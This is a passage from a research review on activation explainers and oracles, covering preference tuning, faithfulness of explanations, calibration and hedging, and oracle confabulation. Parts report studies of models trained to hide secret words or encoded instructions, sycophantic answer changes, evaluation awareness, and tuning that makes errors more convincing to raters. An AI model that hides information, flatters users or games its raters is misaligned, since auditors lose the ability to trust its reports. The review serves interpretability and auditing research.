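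Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, have since removed most of the accuracy loss by splitting the task between two models. The solver is trained only for correctness. The translator rewrites the solver's solutions so that a small verifier can check them, and must keep the final answer even when it is wrong. On grade-school math, the solver reached 57.0% accuracy and the translations 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original game. The prover in that version did no reasoning before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee suggest may explain part of the gap. The translations became shorter and more structured, but nobody tested them on people.

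The translator resembles an activation explainer more than the original prover does, since it describes another model's work and can't change it. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, as 99.8% of translations did. A translator could pass this test by replacing a muddled derivation with a clean one that the solver never used, and the verifier would presumably prefer the clean one. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explaining a model, because a reader can check a legible solution without considering how the model found it. An explanation of an activation is right only if it matches the activation, so unlike a math solution, it can't be checked just by reading it, however easy it is to follow.

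### A preference that improved faithfulness

In *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, Zhao and Daumé (2025) found that DPO made explanations more faithful by their own test. They asked three language models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned to classify hotel and product reviews as truthful or deceptive, to explain their decisions. Such explanations often fail to support the decision. GPT-4, for example, cited a review's very positive language both as a reason to think it truthful and as a reason to think it deceptive.

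Their measure of consistency compares how strongly the model favors its answer with and without the explanation. For a question $q$, an answer $a$, the opposite answer $\neg a$ and an explanation $e$,

$$C(e) = \log\frac{M(a\mid q,e)}{M(\neg a\mid q,e)} - \log\frac{M(a\mid q)}{M(\neg a\mid q)}$$

where $M$ is the probability that the model assigns. Suppose a model gives "truthful" a probability of 80%. An explanation that raises this to 95% scores about +1.6, and one that lowers it to 50% scores about −1.4. Between 62% and 86% of the explanations, depending on the model, scored below zero, so they argued against the answer they were meant to justify.

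For each review, Zhao and Daumé sampled 80 explanations and built DPO pairs from the most and least consistent ones. The average score rose by 1.8 to 6.6 across the three models and two datasets, but it was still negative in half of these cases.

A consistent explanation needn't give the model's actual reason, so a second test checked for faithfulness. A student model saw 10 or 20 reviews with the original model's answers and explanations, then predicted the original model's answers to new reviews without explanations. Students that learned from the tuned explanations did better in all six cases, by 1.5 to 9.7 points of F1. In one case, the student did slightly worse with the untuned explanations than with none, but better than with none when given the tuned ones.

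This result also warrants some caution. The original models were right about most reviews, so any explanation that teaches a student to spot fake reviews will also help it imitate those models, even if the explanation names clues the models never used. An explanation might also raise its consistency score by restating the answer. In an example from the paper, the tuned explanation starts by stating that the review is truthful, while the untuned one starts with its reasons. This is less of a problem for the student test, because students get the answers anyway. Zhao and Daumé didn't ask people to rate the explanations, so we can't say whether tuning made them more or less readable.

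### What the source of preference had to go on

Both sides of the evidence include experiments that used DPO, so the training method can't explain the difference in results. The experiments differ more in what information was available for choosing the preferred text.

| Experiment | Source of preference | Information it used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues | Public reward models | Prompt and response | More unfaithful explanations in 6 of 8 comparisons |
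| The same, with attribution | Public reward models | Also whether removing the cue changed the answer | Fewer than with ordinary DPO in 14 of 16 |
| Wen and colleagues, questions | Reward models fitted to people's choices | Question, answers and argument, but no story | Accuracy flat, errors more convincing |
| Chandna and colleagues | General reward model | Also the full story | Accuracy up from 49% to 72% |
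| Wen and colleagues, programs | Two easiest unit tests | Results of those tests only | Correctness flat, errors harder to catch |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Small verifier plus answer key | Problem, solution and correct answer | Accuracy up, people's checks as reliable as at the start |
| The same, convincingness only | Small verifier | Problem and solution | Accuracy eventually below 20% |
| Zhao and Daumé | The model's own probabilities | Effect of the explanation on the answer | Explanations more useful for predicting the model |

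A rater who has the source text is like the reward model that received the full story when judging an activation explainer's claims about that text, but like the reward model that didn't when judging claims about what the target model was thinking. Wen and colleagues' setup may have been unrealistic for a chatbot, but it is close to the normal situation for claims about the target model's thinking. Their trained model usually lacked the facts too, as an explainer does when the activation doesn't contain what the rater would like to hear about.

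The convincingness-only verifier shows that raters need more than information. They must also be able to use it, and keep using it as tuning changes the explanations. People rating long explanations in a hurry may be more like that small verifier than like the answer key.

The successful measures don't transfer directly to activation explainers either. There is no answer key for the contents of an activation, as there is for math problems and unit tests. Zhao and Daumé's score needs a decision with a clear opposite, and a description such as "the model is planning a rhyme" has none. Developers who apply DPO to activation explainers have therefore had to build their preferences from other measurements. None of the experiments here measured how confident the explanations sounded, which preference tuning can also change.

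Causal evidence looks easier to adapt. Karvonen and colleagues tested activation explainers by editing prompts, and a developer could use the same edits to check whether a suspected cause changed the target model's behavior. Raters could then see the result next to each pair of explanations. Ferreira and colleagues gave such evidence only to reward models, as a blunt confession. Nobody has tested whether human raters would give causal evidence enough weight when it contradicts the more convincing explanation.

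## What preference tuning does to calibration and hedging

An explainer may recover the theme of an activation but not the details. In the awards example, the activation might encode that a comedian hosted the ceremony but not which comedian. The explainer could then write "hosted by a comedian, possibly Mel Brooks" or "hosted by Mel Brooks". The second version is a confabulation because it states a guess as fact. If preference tuning only removes words like "possibly", explanations become a little easier to read, but readers can no longer tell which parts are guesses.

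### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ claims into $M$ bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

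Here $|B_m|$ is the number of claims in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are true, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. Suppose an explainer makes five claims:

| Claim | Confidence | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The text is about an awards ceremony | 90% | Yes |
| The awards are for directing | 90% | Yes |
| The ceremony took place in 2003 | 90% | No |
| A comedian hosted it | 60% | Yes |
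| The host was Mel Brooks | 60% | No |

Two of the three 90% claims are true, a gap of 23 points between confidence and accuracy. One of the two 60% claims is true, a gap of 10 points. The ECE is therefore $\tfrac{3}{5}(0.233) + \tfrac{2}{5}(0.10) = 0.18$. If tuning made the explainer state all five claims with 90% confidence, their accuracy would still be 60%, but the ECE would rise to 0.30.

An explainer that gave every claim 60% confidence would score a perfect 0 here, although readers couldn't use that confidence to decide which claims to trust. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the score from the CHIVE experiments, which measures how well confidence separates true claims from false ones. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

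A model's confidence can be measured in several ways. Stated confidence is the certainty expressed in the model's text, as a number or in words like "possibly". Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, and readers normally don't see it. Researchers can also sample many answers to the same question and use the share that agree as the measure of confidence.

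### Before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known early result. On a subset of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the pre-trained model's token probabilities for the four answer letters closely matched its accuracy. This calibration was much worse after post-training, even though the model had become more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers. The pre-trained model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on that test, while the post-trained model did far better.

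Current models show the same loss of calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the base and post-trained versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. The table shows ECE averaged over the six models.

| Confidence measure | Base | Post-trained | Post-trained, in chat format |
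|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of each answer letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Token probability of "true" when asked if an answer is correct | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The stated percentages look especially bad because the researchers asked about all four options, including the wrong ones. The score of 0.61 is not much better than the 0.75 a model would get by claiming to be certain of every option. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with post-training and by another 1.1 with the chat format.

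Post-training can harm the calibration of one kind of confidence much more than another. In the larger Qwen3 model, the error for the probability of "true" rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, while the error for stated percentages rose from 0.40 to 0.68. In the smaller Gemma 3 model, the error for the probability of "true" rose more, from 0.02 to 0.65. Earlier studies disagree about which kind is better calibrated, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on the method of comparison even when the answers are the same. The result also depends on the input. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on translated MMLU questions and found the two kinds about equally calibrated in English, but in African languages the ECE was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probability.

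Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. When they moved the same answer from the model's turn to the user's, average confidence fell by 16 to 27 points, depending on how they measured it, and calibration improved. Someone who wants an explainer to rate its own explanation could try presenting the explanation as another person's.

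These comparisons don't isolate preference tuning from the rest of post-training. Studies of raters and reward models provide more direct evidence about preferences.

### The bias against hedging

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions that changed the tone. Crowdworkers then marked errors in 1,500 outputs, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of them. The table shows the percentage of outputs in which each group found errors, excluding refusals. An output is inconsistent if it misrepresents information in the request, much as an explainer might misdescribe its source text.

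| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistent, crowdworkers | Inconsistent, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

The assertive outputs had the most errors, and crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. Even if every error they marked was real, they caught only about 57% of the factual errors in cautious text and 9% in assertive text. They missed the rest despite instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. These rates are rough because the researchers checked only a subset, but they fall on either side of the 50% threshold in the theory section's worked example, so a change of tone alone could reverse the effect of tuning.

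Hosking and colleagues found that ratings of overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68, though they note that good answers may simply sound more assertive. In a separate experiment with 900 outputs, they estimated that, of all the error types, refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. An explainer tuned on such scores would probably learn to guess even when the right output is "I can't tell."

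Raters' dislike of uncertainty also appears in the data that developers use to train reward models. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets for expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", and of certainty, such as "I'm certain". Uncertainty appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Certainty was also slightly less common in preferred texts, at 2.72% against 2.95%. Annotators therefore favored plain statements and penalized hedges, but didn't favor emphatic confidence.

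This difference is small, but tuning can amplify it. Judging by the figures, annotators chose a hedged text about 47% of the time. If hedging were the only difference between the texts, the exact solution for preference tuning at $\beta = 0.1$ would cut the odds of a hedged text to about a third of their starting value. A reward model can also exaggerate the bias. Zhou and colleagues gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, with various phrases as replies. Plain phrases scored 4.03 on average, phrases expressing certainty 0.82, and phrases expressing uncertainty −1.86. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the gap of 5.89 between plain and uncertain phrases means the plain one would be chosen 99.7% of the time.

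Removing a hedge has nearly the same effect on readers as claiming certainty. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the opening words of an AI's answer to a hard trivia question and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They chose to rely on it about 90% of the time when the phrasing was plain or certain, and about 10% when it was uncertain. A false claim like "hosted by Mel Brooks" can therefore mislead readers even without an "I'm sure".

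People hedge more when they know less, so annotators in the dataset comparison may have rejected hedged texts because the texts were worse rather than because they hedged. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ruled this out for reward models by adding a random confidence score, either from 7 to 10 or from 0 to 3, to copies of the same response. The reward models consistently preferred the copies with high scores, whether annotators had originally chosen or rejected the response.

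The effect on trained models is less clear than that bias suggests. Leng and colleagues report that ordinary RLHF worsened calibration, but in their own results for Llama3-8B, calibration mostly improved. The ECE of stated confidence fell in 9 of 12 comparisons across six datasets and two prompt styles, apparently because accuracy rose while confidence stayed near its maximum. On grade-school math with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident throughout, those figures imply an average stated confidence of about 98% before RLHF and nearly 100% after it. AUROC was close to 0.5 both before and after, so stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, even though ECE had improved.

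In another version, some of the training prompts asked for a confidence score, so the biased reward model could influence it directly. ECE then rose above its pre-RLHF level in 9 of 12 comparisons. This version is more relevant to an activation explainer whose raters see its hedges.

Preference tuning doesn't always reduce hedging. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 mentions that RLHF could make the model hedge excessively on harmless requests. Whether tuning increases or reduces hedging depends on what raters reward. A developer could instruct them to reward justified doubt, but they would have to know when doubt is justified.

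### Rewarding honest confidence

Leng and colleagues corrected the reward model with extra training pairs that reward high confidence scores after responses annotators preferred and low scores after responses they rejected. A DPO version reduced ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.29 to 0.10 for a Mistral model, without lowering accuracy. But the method uses preference as a substitute for correctness, so if raters prefer a vivid falsehood about an activation, it would train the explainer to state that falsehood with high confidence.

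A proper scoring rule uses the truth instead. It is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the stated confidence equals the real chance of being right. The Brier score, the squared difference between confidence and outcome, is one example. Suppose an explainer names a host and has a 60% chance of being right. If it states confidence $q$, the penalty is $(1-q)^2$ if the name is right and $q^2$ if it is wrong. For a general chance $p$ of being right, the expected penalty is

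$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the first is zero only at $q = p$. For $p = 0.6$, the table compares this penalty with a simpler one, the absolute difference between confidence and outcome.

| Stated confidence | Brier, if right | Brier, if wrong | Brier, expected | Absolute difference, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
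| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | **0.24** | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | **0.40** |

Penalizing the explainer by the absolute difference between its stated probability and the outcome would teach it to exaggerate, because claiming certainty gives the lowest expected penalty. The Brier score squares that difference, which makes the expected penalty lowest when the explainer states the probability it actually assigns.

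A model trained only on the Brier score could get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding a point for a correct answer. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states that as its confidence, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Adding a point doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. With the logarithmic rule, an answer with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.23 if the model states 10% confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0.

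Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They tested it on new questions of this kind and on six other datasets.

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
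| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding correctness alone made calibration worse on the other datasets, so a reward that treats a lucky guess like a confident right answer can produce overconfidence even without biased human raters. Adding the Brier term lowered accuracy on the original task by less than a point, but responses averaged 249 tokens instead of 92 because the model also wrote out an analysis of its uncertainty. Without the analysis, responses averaged 113 tokens and ECE was 0.09. ECE on the other datasets was still high, at 0.21. In a separate math experiment, a short warm-up on examples of uncertainty analysis gave the best calibration but reduced accuracy on other datasets to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the warm-up.

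Several newer methods build on this one. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares five methods, including the original, and finds that changing the initial round of calibration fine-tuning improved both calibration and accuracy for all five. *CALIBER* (2026) also trains the confidence that a model states before it starts reasoning, when the training signal is weaker and the estimates can collapse to a few values.

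All these methods need answers that a program can mark as right or wrong. Free-text explanations create another problem if the explainer can choose what to claim. "An award ceremony was held" is almost certain to be true and earns almost a full point, while naming the host with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36. The reward would therefore make the explainer honest but vague.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) offers a way around this by scoring the forecasts that readers make after reading a text. Because human forecasts are expensive, the researchers trained the model with simulated readers and then tested it with human ones. The forecasts became better calibrated, and accuracy matched or exceeded that of strong models tuned for factuality. The improvement carried over to scientific questions very different from the training data.

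This approach would reward an explainer for informative hedges. Suppose the reader has to forecast whether Carl Reiner hosted the awards, and the evidence in the activation justifies 60% confidence. If the explanation mentions only that a ceremony took place, the reader might say 10%, for an expected Brier penalty of 0.49. If it states without a hedge that Reiner hosted, the reader might say 100%, for a penalty of 0.40. A reader who sees "probably Carl Reiner" and says 60% has a penalty of 0.24. The training would need questions with known answers, which limits it mostly to claims about the source text.

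### Calibration of activation explainers

We have found no published study that measures an activation explainer's calibration before and after preference tuning. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured the calibration of four activation oracles, but the oracles' training involved no ratings. These oracles often answer even when they have little evidence, and on the secret-word test described earlier, they were right on 17% to 65% of samples.

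Asking an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal on any of the four. In one pair of examples, an oracle gave 100% confidence for both a right answer and a wrong one. When the researchers sampled 20 answers instead, agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. This agreement was the best-calibrated measure for free-text answers, and tuning it took only five labeled secret words. When the researchers knew the 20 possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one worked better and more than doubled accuracy in the best case. Agreement can also be used to decide when to abstain. Torrielli and colleagues describe earlier work by Bauer et al. that discards answers when too few samples agree.

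The oracles are chat models with a small set of added weights, so their uninformative claims of confidence may come from the chat models' post-training. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes the same problem in ordinary chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which report near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. But oracle training didn't teach calibration either, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

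The claim that tuning an explainer on human ratings would make it hedge less is an inference rather than a finding, and it assumes that people judge descriptions of activations as they judge chatbot answers. Specialists who know how often explainers invent details might value a "possibly" more than crowdworkers do. Raters who can see the source text could also reward a correct hedge over a wrong name, though they might still prefer a right name without a hedge to the same name with one, which would encourage the explainer to guess.

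Whether agreement between samples would remain a useful measure of confidence after tuning depends on what the raters prefer. Suppose an untuned explainer names Carl Reiner half the time and Mel Brooks half the time, usually with a "possibly". If raters dislike the "possibly" but don't care which name they read, tuning removes the hedge and leaves the names evenly split, so repeated sampling would still reveal the uncertainty. If raters also choose Brooks over Reiner 62% of the time, perhaps because Brooks is more famous, the ideal tuned explainer at $\beta = 0.1$ names Brooks 99.3% of the time. In most cases all 20 samples would then name Brooks, the wrong host. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds that base models are remarkably well calibrated when researchers group sampled answers by meaning. A developer might therefore do better to keep the untuned explainer and estimate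 confidence from its samples, though nobody has tested this on activations.

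## Explainers trained to answer questions

Activation oracles are trained on labelled questions and answers, without ratings of their output. If their answers are still fluent but often wrong, then explanations can be readable and unreliable without preference tuning. Anyone who tuned an oracle on ratings would then have to separate the errors caused by tuning from those the oracle already made.

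### How an oracle learns to answer

An oracle is usually a fine-tuned copy of the target model. In the design by Karvonen and colleagues, it runs its prompt through its first two layers, and the program then adds the activations saved from the target model at the placeholders:

$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

Here $h_i$ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder $i$ and $v_i$ is the saved one. The saved activation keeps its direction but is rescaled to the length of $h_i$. If the oracle's own activation has length 50 and the saved one has length 400, the saved one shrinks to 50 before the addition. The oracle's remaining layers process the sum like any other activation, and the oracle writes its answer.

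Labelled answers are harder to get, since nobody can look up what an activation means. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt got around this in *LatentQA* by controlling the text. The target model receives an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and a second language model, which is also given the instruction, writes answers to questions about the target's behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example from a conversation about paradoxes in quantum mechanics. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the labelled answer mentions the paradoxes and adds that they are "sparking curiosity and deeper inquiry". The oracle also learns to write phrases like this, which nobody could check against an activation.

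Karvonen and colleagues used 64,000 examples of this kind. They added 336,000 yes/no questions from existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive, and 600,000 examples in which the oracle predicts the words just before or after the saved activations. The prediction task needs no labels, so only the amount of available text limits the number of examples. The full mix gave the best results in ten of twelve comparisons.

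The training objective can produce invented details without any help from raters. For a question $q$, activations $v$ and a labelled answer $a$, the oracle minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(a \mid q, v)\big]$$

The oracle minimizes its loss by giving each answer a probability equal to how often that answer is the label among examples it can't tell apart. Suppose that for activations like the awards one, which shows only that the host was a comedian, the labels name Carl Reiner 50% of the time, Mel Brooks 30% and Steve Martin 20%. The ideal oracle names them in the same proportions and is right $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 38\%$ of the time. It never answers that the activation doesn't show the host, because that answer is never a label.

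### What oracles have uncovered

The main successes come from target models trained to hide something. In the secret-word test, which used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, a version of Llama 3.3 70B follows an encoded instruction and refuses to reveal it. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for earlier interpretability methods, although prompting the model in the right way worked better still. The oracle was trained only on activations from the original models, and the secrets did not appear in any readable text, so it can't have copied the answers from the prompt.

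Karvonen and colleagues also looked for the effects of harmful training. They fine-tuned six models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or the promotion of dangerous sports, mixed with ordinary chat. For each model, they gave the oracle the difference between its activations and those of the original model on a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. An auditing agent read ten of the oracle's descriptions and guessed what the training had been about. The agent averaged 2 points out of 5, which corresponds to identifying the subject but not that the advice was bad. An earlier method that needed tuning for each task scored the same. Most of the six models behaved normally outside their subject, so a higher score may have been impossible.

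### Invented and empty answers

The same kind of training produces unreliable answers. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles on the LatentQA data, simple rewordings of a question moved test scores by about 10 points in either direction. One oracle, asked to explain a model's response to a query about bypassing electronic locks, replied that users choose "C4YOURSELF" because it is "sticky" in their minds. This explanation about memorable brand names had nothing to do with the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find such fabrications harder to detect than those of their autoencoders, because an oracle can build a plausible story around the question it receives, while the autoencoders receive none. They trained the oracles on only one narrow dataset, which they think probably made both problems worse.

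*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli et al., 2026) tested publicly released oracles for Qwen3. Their answers were often too vague to be wrong, and when asked for specifics, the oracles gave confident but made-up details. Jakkli and colleagues also designed three tasks in which recovering the nearby text wouldn't help. When asked for the result of a sum before the target model had written that result, the oracle gave the same few numbers regardless of the sum. It also couldn't reliably detect when the target had changed its answer to please the user, or identify the information missing from a logic puzzle. It performed at or near chance on all three tasks.

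Part of this failure comes from how an oracle puts what it has detected into words. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues found that Qwen oracles tend to answer "no" to any yes/no question. On a test for answers that flatter the user, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, which is chance. But it usually gave "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct, and ranking the cases by that probability gave an AUROC of 0.83. The oracle had detected a difference that its written answers did not show. Torrielli and colleagues describe a related problem in the secret-word test, where generic words such as "secret" take probability away from the actual word.

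Some researchers therefore ignore the oracle's text. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether the target model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, and compares the scores for the two words. It asks the question with the words in both orders, because the oracle may be biased toward whichever comes last. People who read ordinary explanations never see these scores, and raters wouldn't see them either.

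### Better questions

Bauer and colleagues blame much of the vagueness and invention on the LatentQA questions. Many are about details of a complicated prompt that the activations may not contain, so training rewards guessing. The questions also concern text that someone else wrote for the target model, and reveal little about the model's own reasoning.

For the replacement data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a passage of the target model's written reasoning in two and asks questions about the second part. It picks questions that are hard to answer from the text of the first part but could plausibly be answered from the first part's activations. Bauer and colleagues also trained the oracle to predict text that the target model had written itself, gave it activations from five neighboring layers, and doubled the strength of the inserted activations.

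They built AObench, a set of 11 tests, to measure the results. One test checks whether the oracle's answers differ when it is given activations from identical words in different contexts, so an oracle that only recovers those words would fail.

| Measure (higher is better) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AObench overall, adjusted for chance | 0.244 | 0.435 |
| Avoiding invented details | 68.8% | 84.6% |
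| Being specific, adjusted for chance | 0.076 | 0.205 |

The new questions alone raised the overall score to 0.310, the largest single gain. They also made confabulation look worse at first, because a claim has to be specific before it can turn out false. Human ratings could have the same effect. Raters who reward specific answers might appear to be causing confabulation when they are partly exposing ignorance that vague wording had hidden. Researchers would need to measure specificity and error together to distinguish the two.

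The improved oracle still often invents details. Bauer and colleagues found that supplying activations from more positions reduced these inventions roughly in proportion to the number of positions. Repeated sampling also helps. On the secret-word test, keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases passed that filter. This fits the training objective, which teaches an oracle to vary its answer when the activation doesn't determine it.

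### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

As the example of Alice's country showed, an oracle can answer correctly from its own knowledge. Anthropic's summary of the method adds that it can also draw conclusions the target model hasn't, for instance by working out from scattered clues that a user is Irish.

Li and colleagues, in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, began with a test that earlier work had used as evidence for such explainers. The test asks for facts such as the currency of a country named in the input. Llama 3.1 8B, trained as a LatentQA oracle, answered 64% of the questions correctly from activations. Without that training, the same model also scored 64% by reading the input. For Ministral, reading the input worked better, with 68% correct against 61% from activations. Success on this test therefore shows that the activations preserve the input,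 which the researcher already has.

To separate what the target model knows from what the oracle knows, they built PersonaQA, a collection of biographies of fictional people. They trained only the target model on the biographies, gave it prompts about these people, and asked the oracle about their country, favorite food and so on. In the first version, the facts suit the names, so guessing from stereotypes often gives the right answer. The second version shuffles the facts among the people, and the third uses made-up names and facts.

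| Version | Country, input only | Country, oracle | Music, input only | Music, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that suit the name | 36% | 72% | 9% | 33% |
| Shuffled facts | 2% | 3% | 2% | 6% |
| Made-up names and facts | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The oracle did well only when the answer could be guessed. With activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the facts the model had learned. A rater who saw only the name and the answer would probably have found those answers convincing.

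Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, with an explainer trained on the made-up facts and a target model that wasn't. A faithful explainer should have scored zero, but the oracle scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute. Some of its correct answers may have been guesses. In a closely related experiment, each attribute had at most ten possible values, so a random choice among them would be right at least 10% of the time. But even a correct guess attributes to the target model a fact it was never trained on.

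More varied training reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Karvonen and colleagues raised accuracy on their own version of the shuffled test from about 5% for untrained open models to about 14%, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. They point out that the facts may be barely present in the activations. The target models correctly answered over 80% of open questions about the people but only about 55% of yes/no questions, where guessing gives 50%. If so, the oracle's low accuracy is understandable, but it still should not have given answers that the activations don't support.

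### Models that explain themselves

If explainers rely on their own knowledge, a model should be the best explainer of itself. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target. They trained several models on existing descriptions of Llama's SAE features, inserting each feature's direction into the explainer's input. They then tested the explainers on new features, on whole activations, and on differences between activations for two similar sentences. The table gives simulation scores.

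| Explainer | New features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target itself) | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after matching its activations to the target's | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Copying the description of the most similar known feature | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.19 |

On whole activations, Qwen did worse than copying an existing description, although it can write English as well as Llama. The explainers received no input text in this test, so Llama must have done better than Qwen because it read the vectors better. This is good evidence that supervised training can teach a model to describe activations with some accuracy.

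Results were more mixed on a second task, in which the explainer had to predict what the target would write after researchers replaced part of its activations on one sentence with activations from another. Qwen predicted its own output exactly in 64% of cases, and Llama predicted Qwen's in 54%. But when Li, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen without showing it the replacement activation, it was still right in 60% of cases. Most of its success, and more than half of its lead over Llama, therefore didn't depend on seeing that activation. A model that shares the target's weights can often predict the target's behavior from what it would do itself.

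A third task was an exception to the rule that models explain themselves best. The explainer predicted whether a hint had changed the target's answer to a multiple-choice question, and what the answer would have been without the hint. Qwen was right about Llama 33% of the time, compared with 18% for Llama predicting itself.

These results are consistent with PersonaQA. A copy of the target reads the target's activations well and also guesses well, because the two models have learned the same things. The guesses become unreliable when the target has learned something the copy hasn't, which is usually the case when an auditor suspects that training has gone wrong.

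### Learning to leave things out

Training the oracle on activations from the suspect model itself, one possible remedy, can make the oracle less accurate. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested this with versions of Qwen3-8B that hide one of five words. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 35% for those trained on a model hiding the same word.

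Bersia and Gaintseva could still detect the secret word in the oracle's own activations with a simple classifier, and they traced the failure to the middle and later layers, where the oracle prepares its answer. The oracle probably learned to ignore the word because it left a trace in nearly every training example while the labelled answers were about other things. The effect was smaller for target models that refused to discuss the word at all, which were harder for every oracle to read.

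This is unfaithfulness by omission, and ratings would be a poor way to correct it because a rater can't mark an explanation down for leaving out a fact the rater doesn't know.

### How much happens without ratings

None of these oracles was trained on ratings of its answers, but most have some connection to preference tuning. Karvonen and colleagues started from chat models, and OpenAI's o1, also a chat model, wrote the LatentQA data. The fluent, assertive style could have come from either the starting models or the o1-written data.

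The PersonaQA results for Llama are the best evidence that an explainer can make these errors without starting from a preference-tuned model. Li and colleagues started with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no preference tuning, and the oracle still substituted its own guesses for the target's knowledge. It had learned to answer from text written by o1, so preference tuning may still have had some influence, but the training objective and the oracle's own knowledge are enough to explain the errors.

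Li, Guo and colleagues come closer to measuring what an explainer inherits from post-training. After the same explainer training, the post-trained Instruct version of Llama scored 0.02 to 0.03 lower than the base version. This small gap may have nothing to do with preference tuning, because the target was the base model and explainers did better the more they resembled the target. Repeating the test with the Instruct version as the target would help to separate the two explanations.

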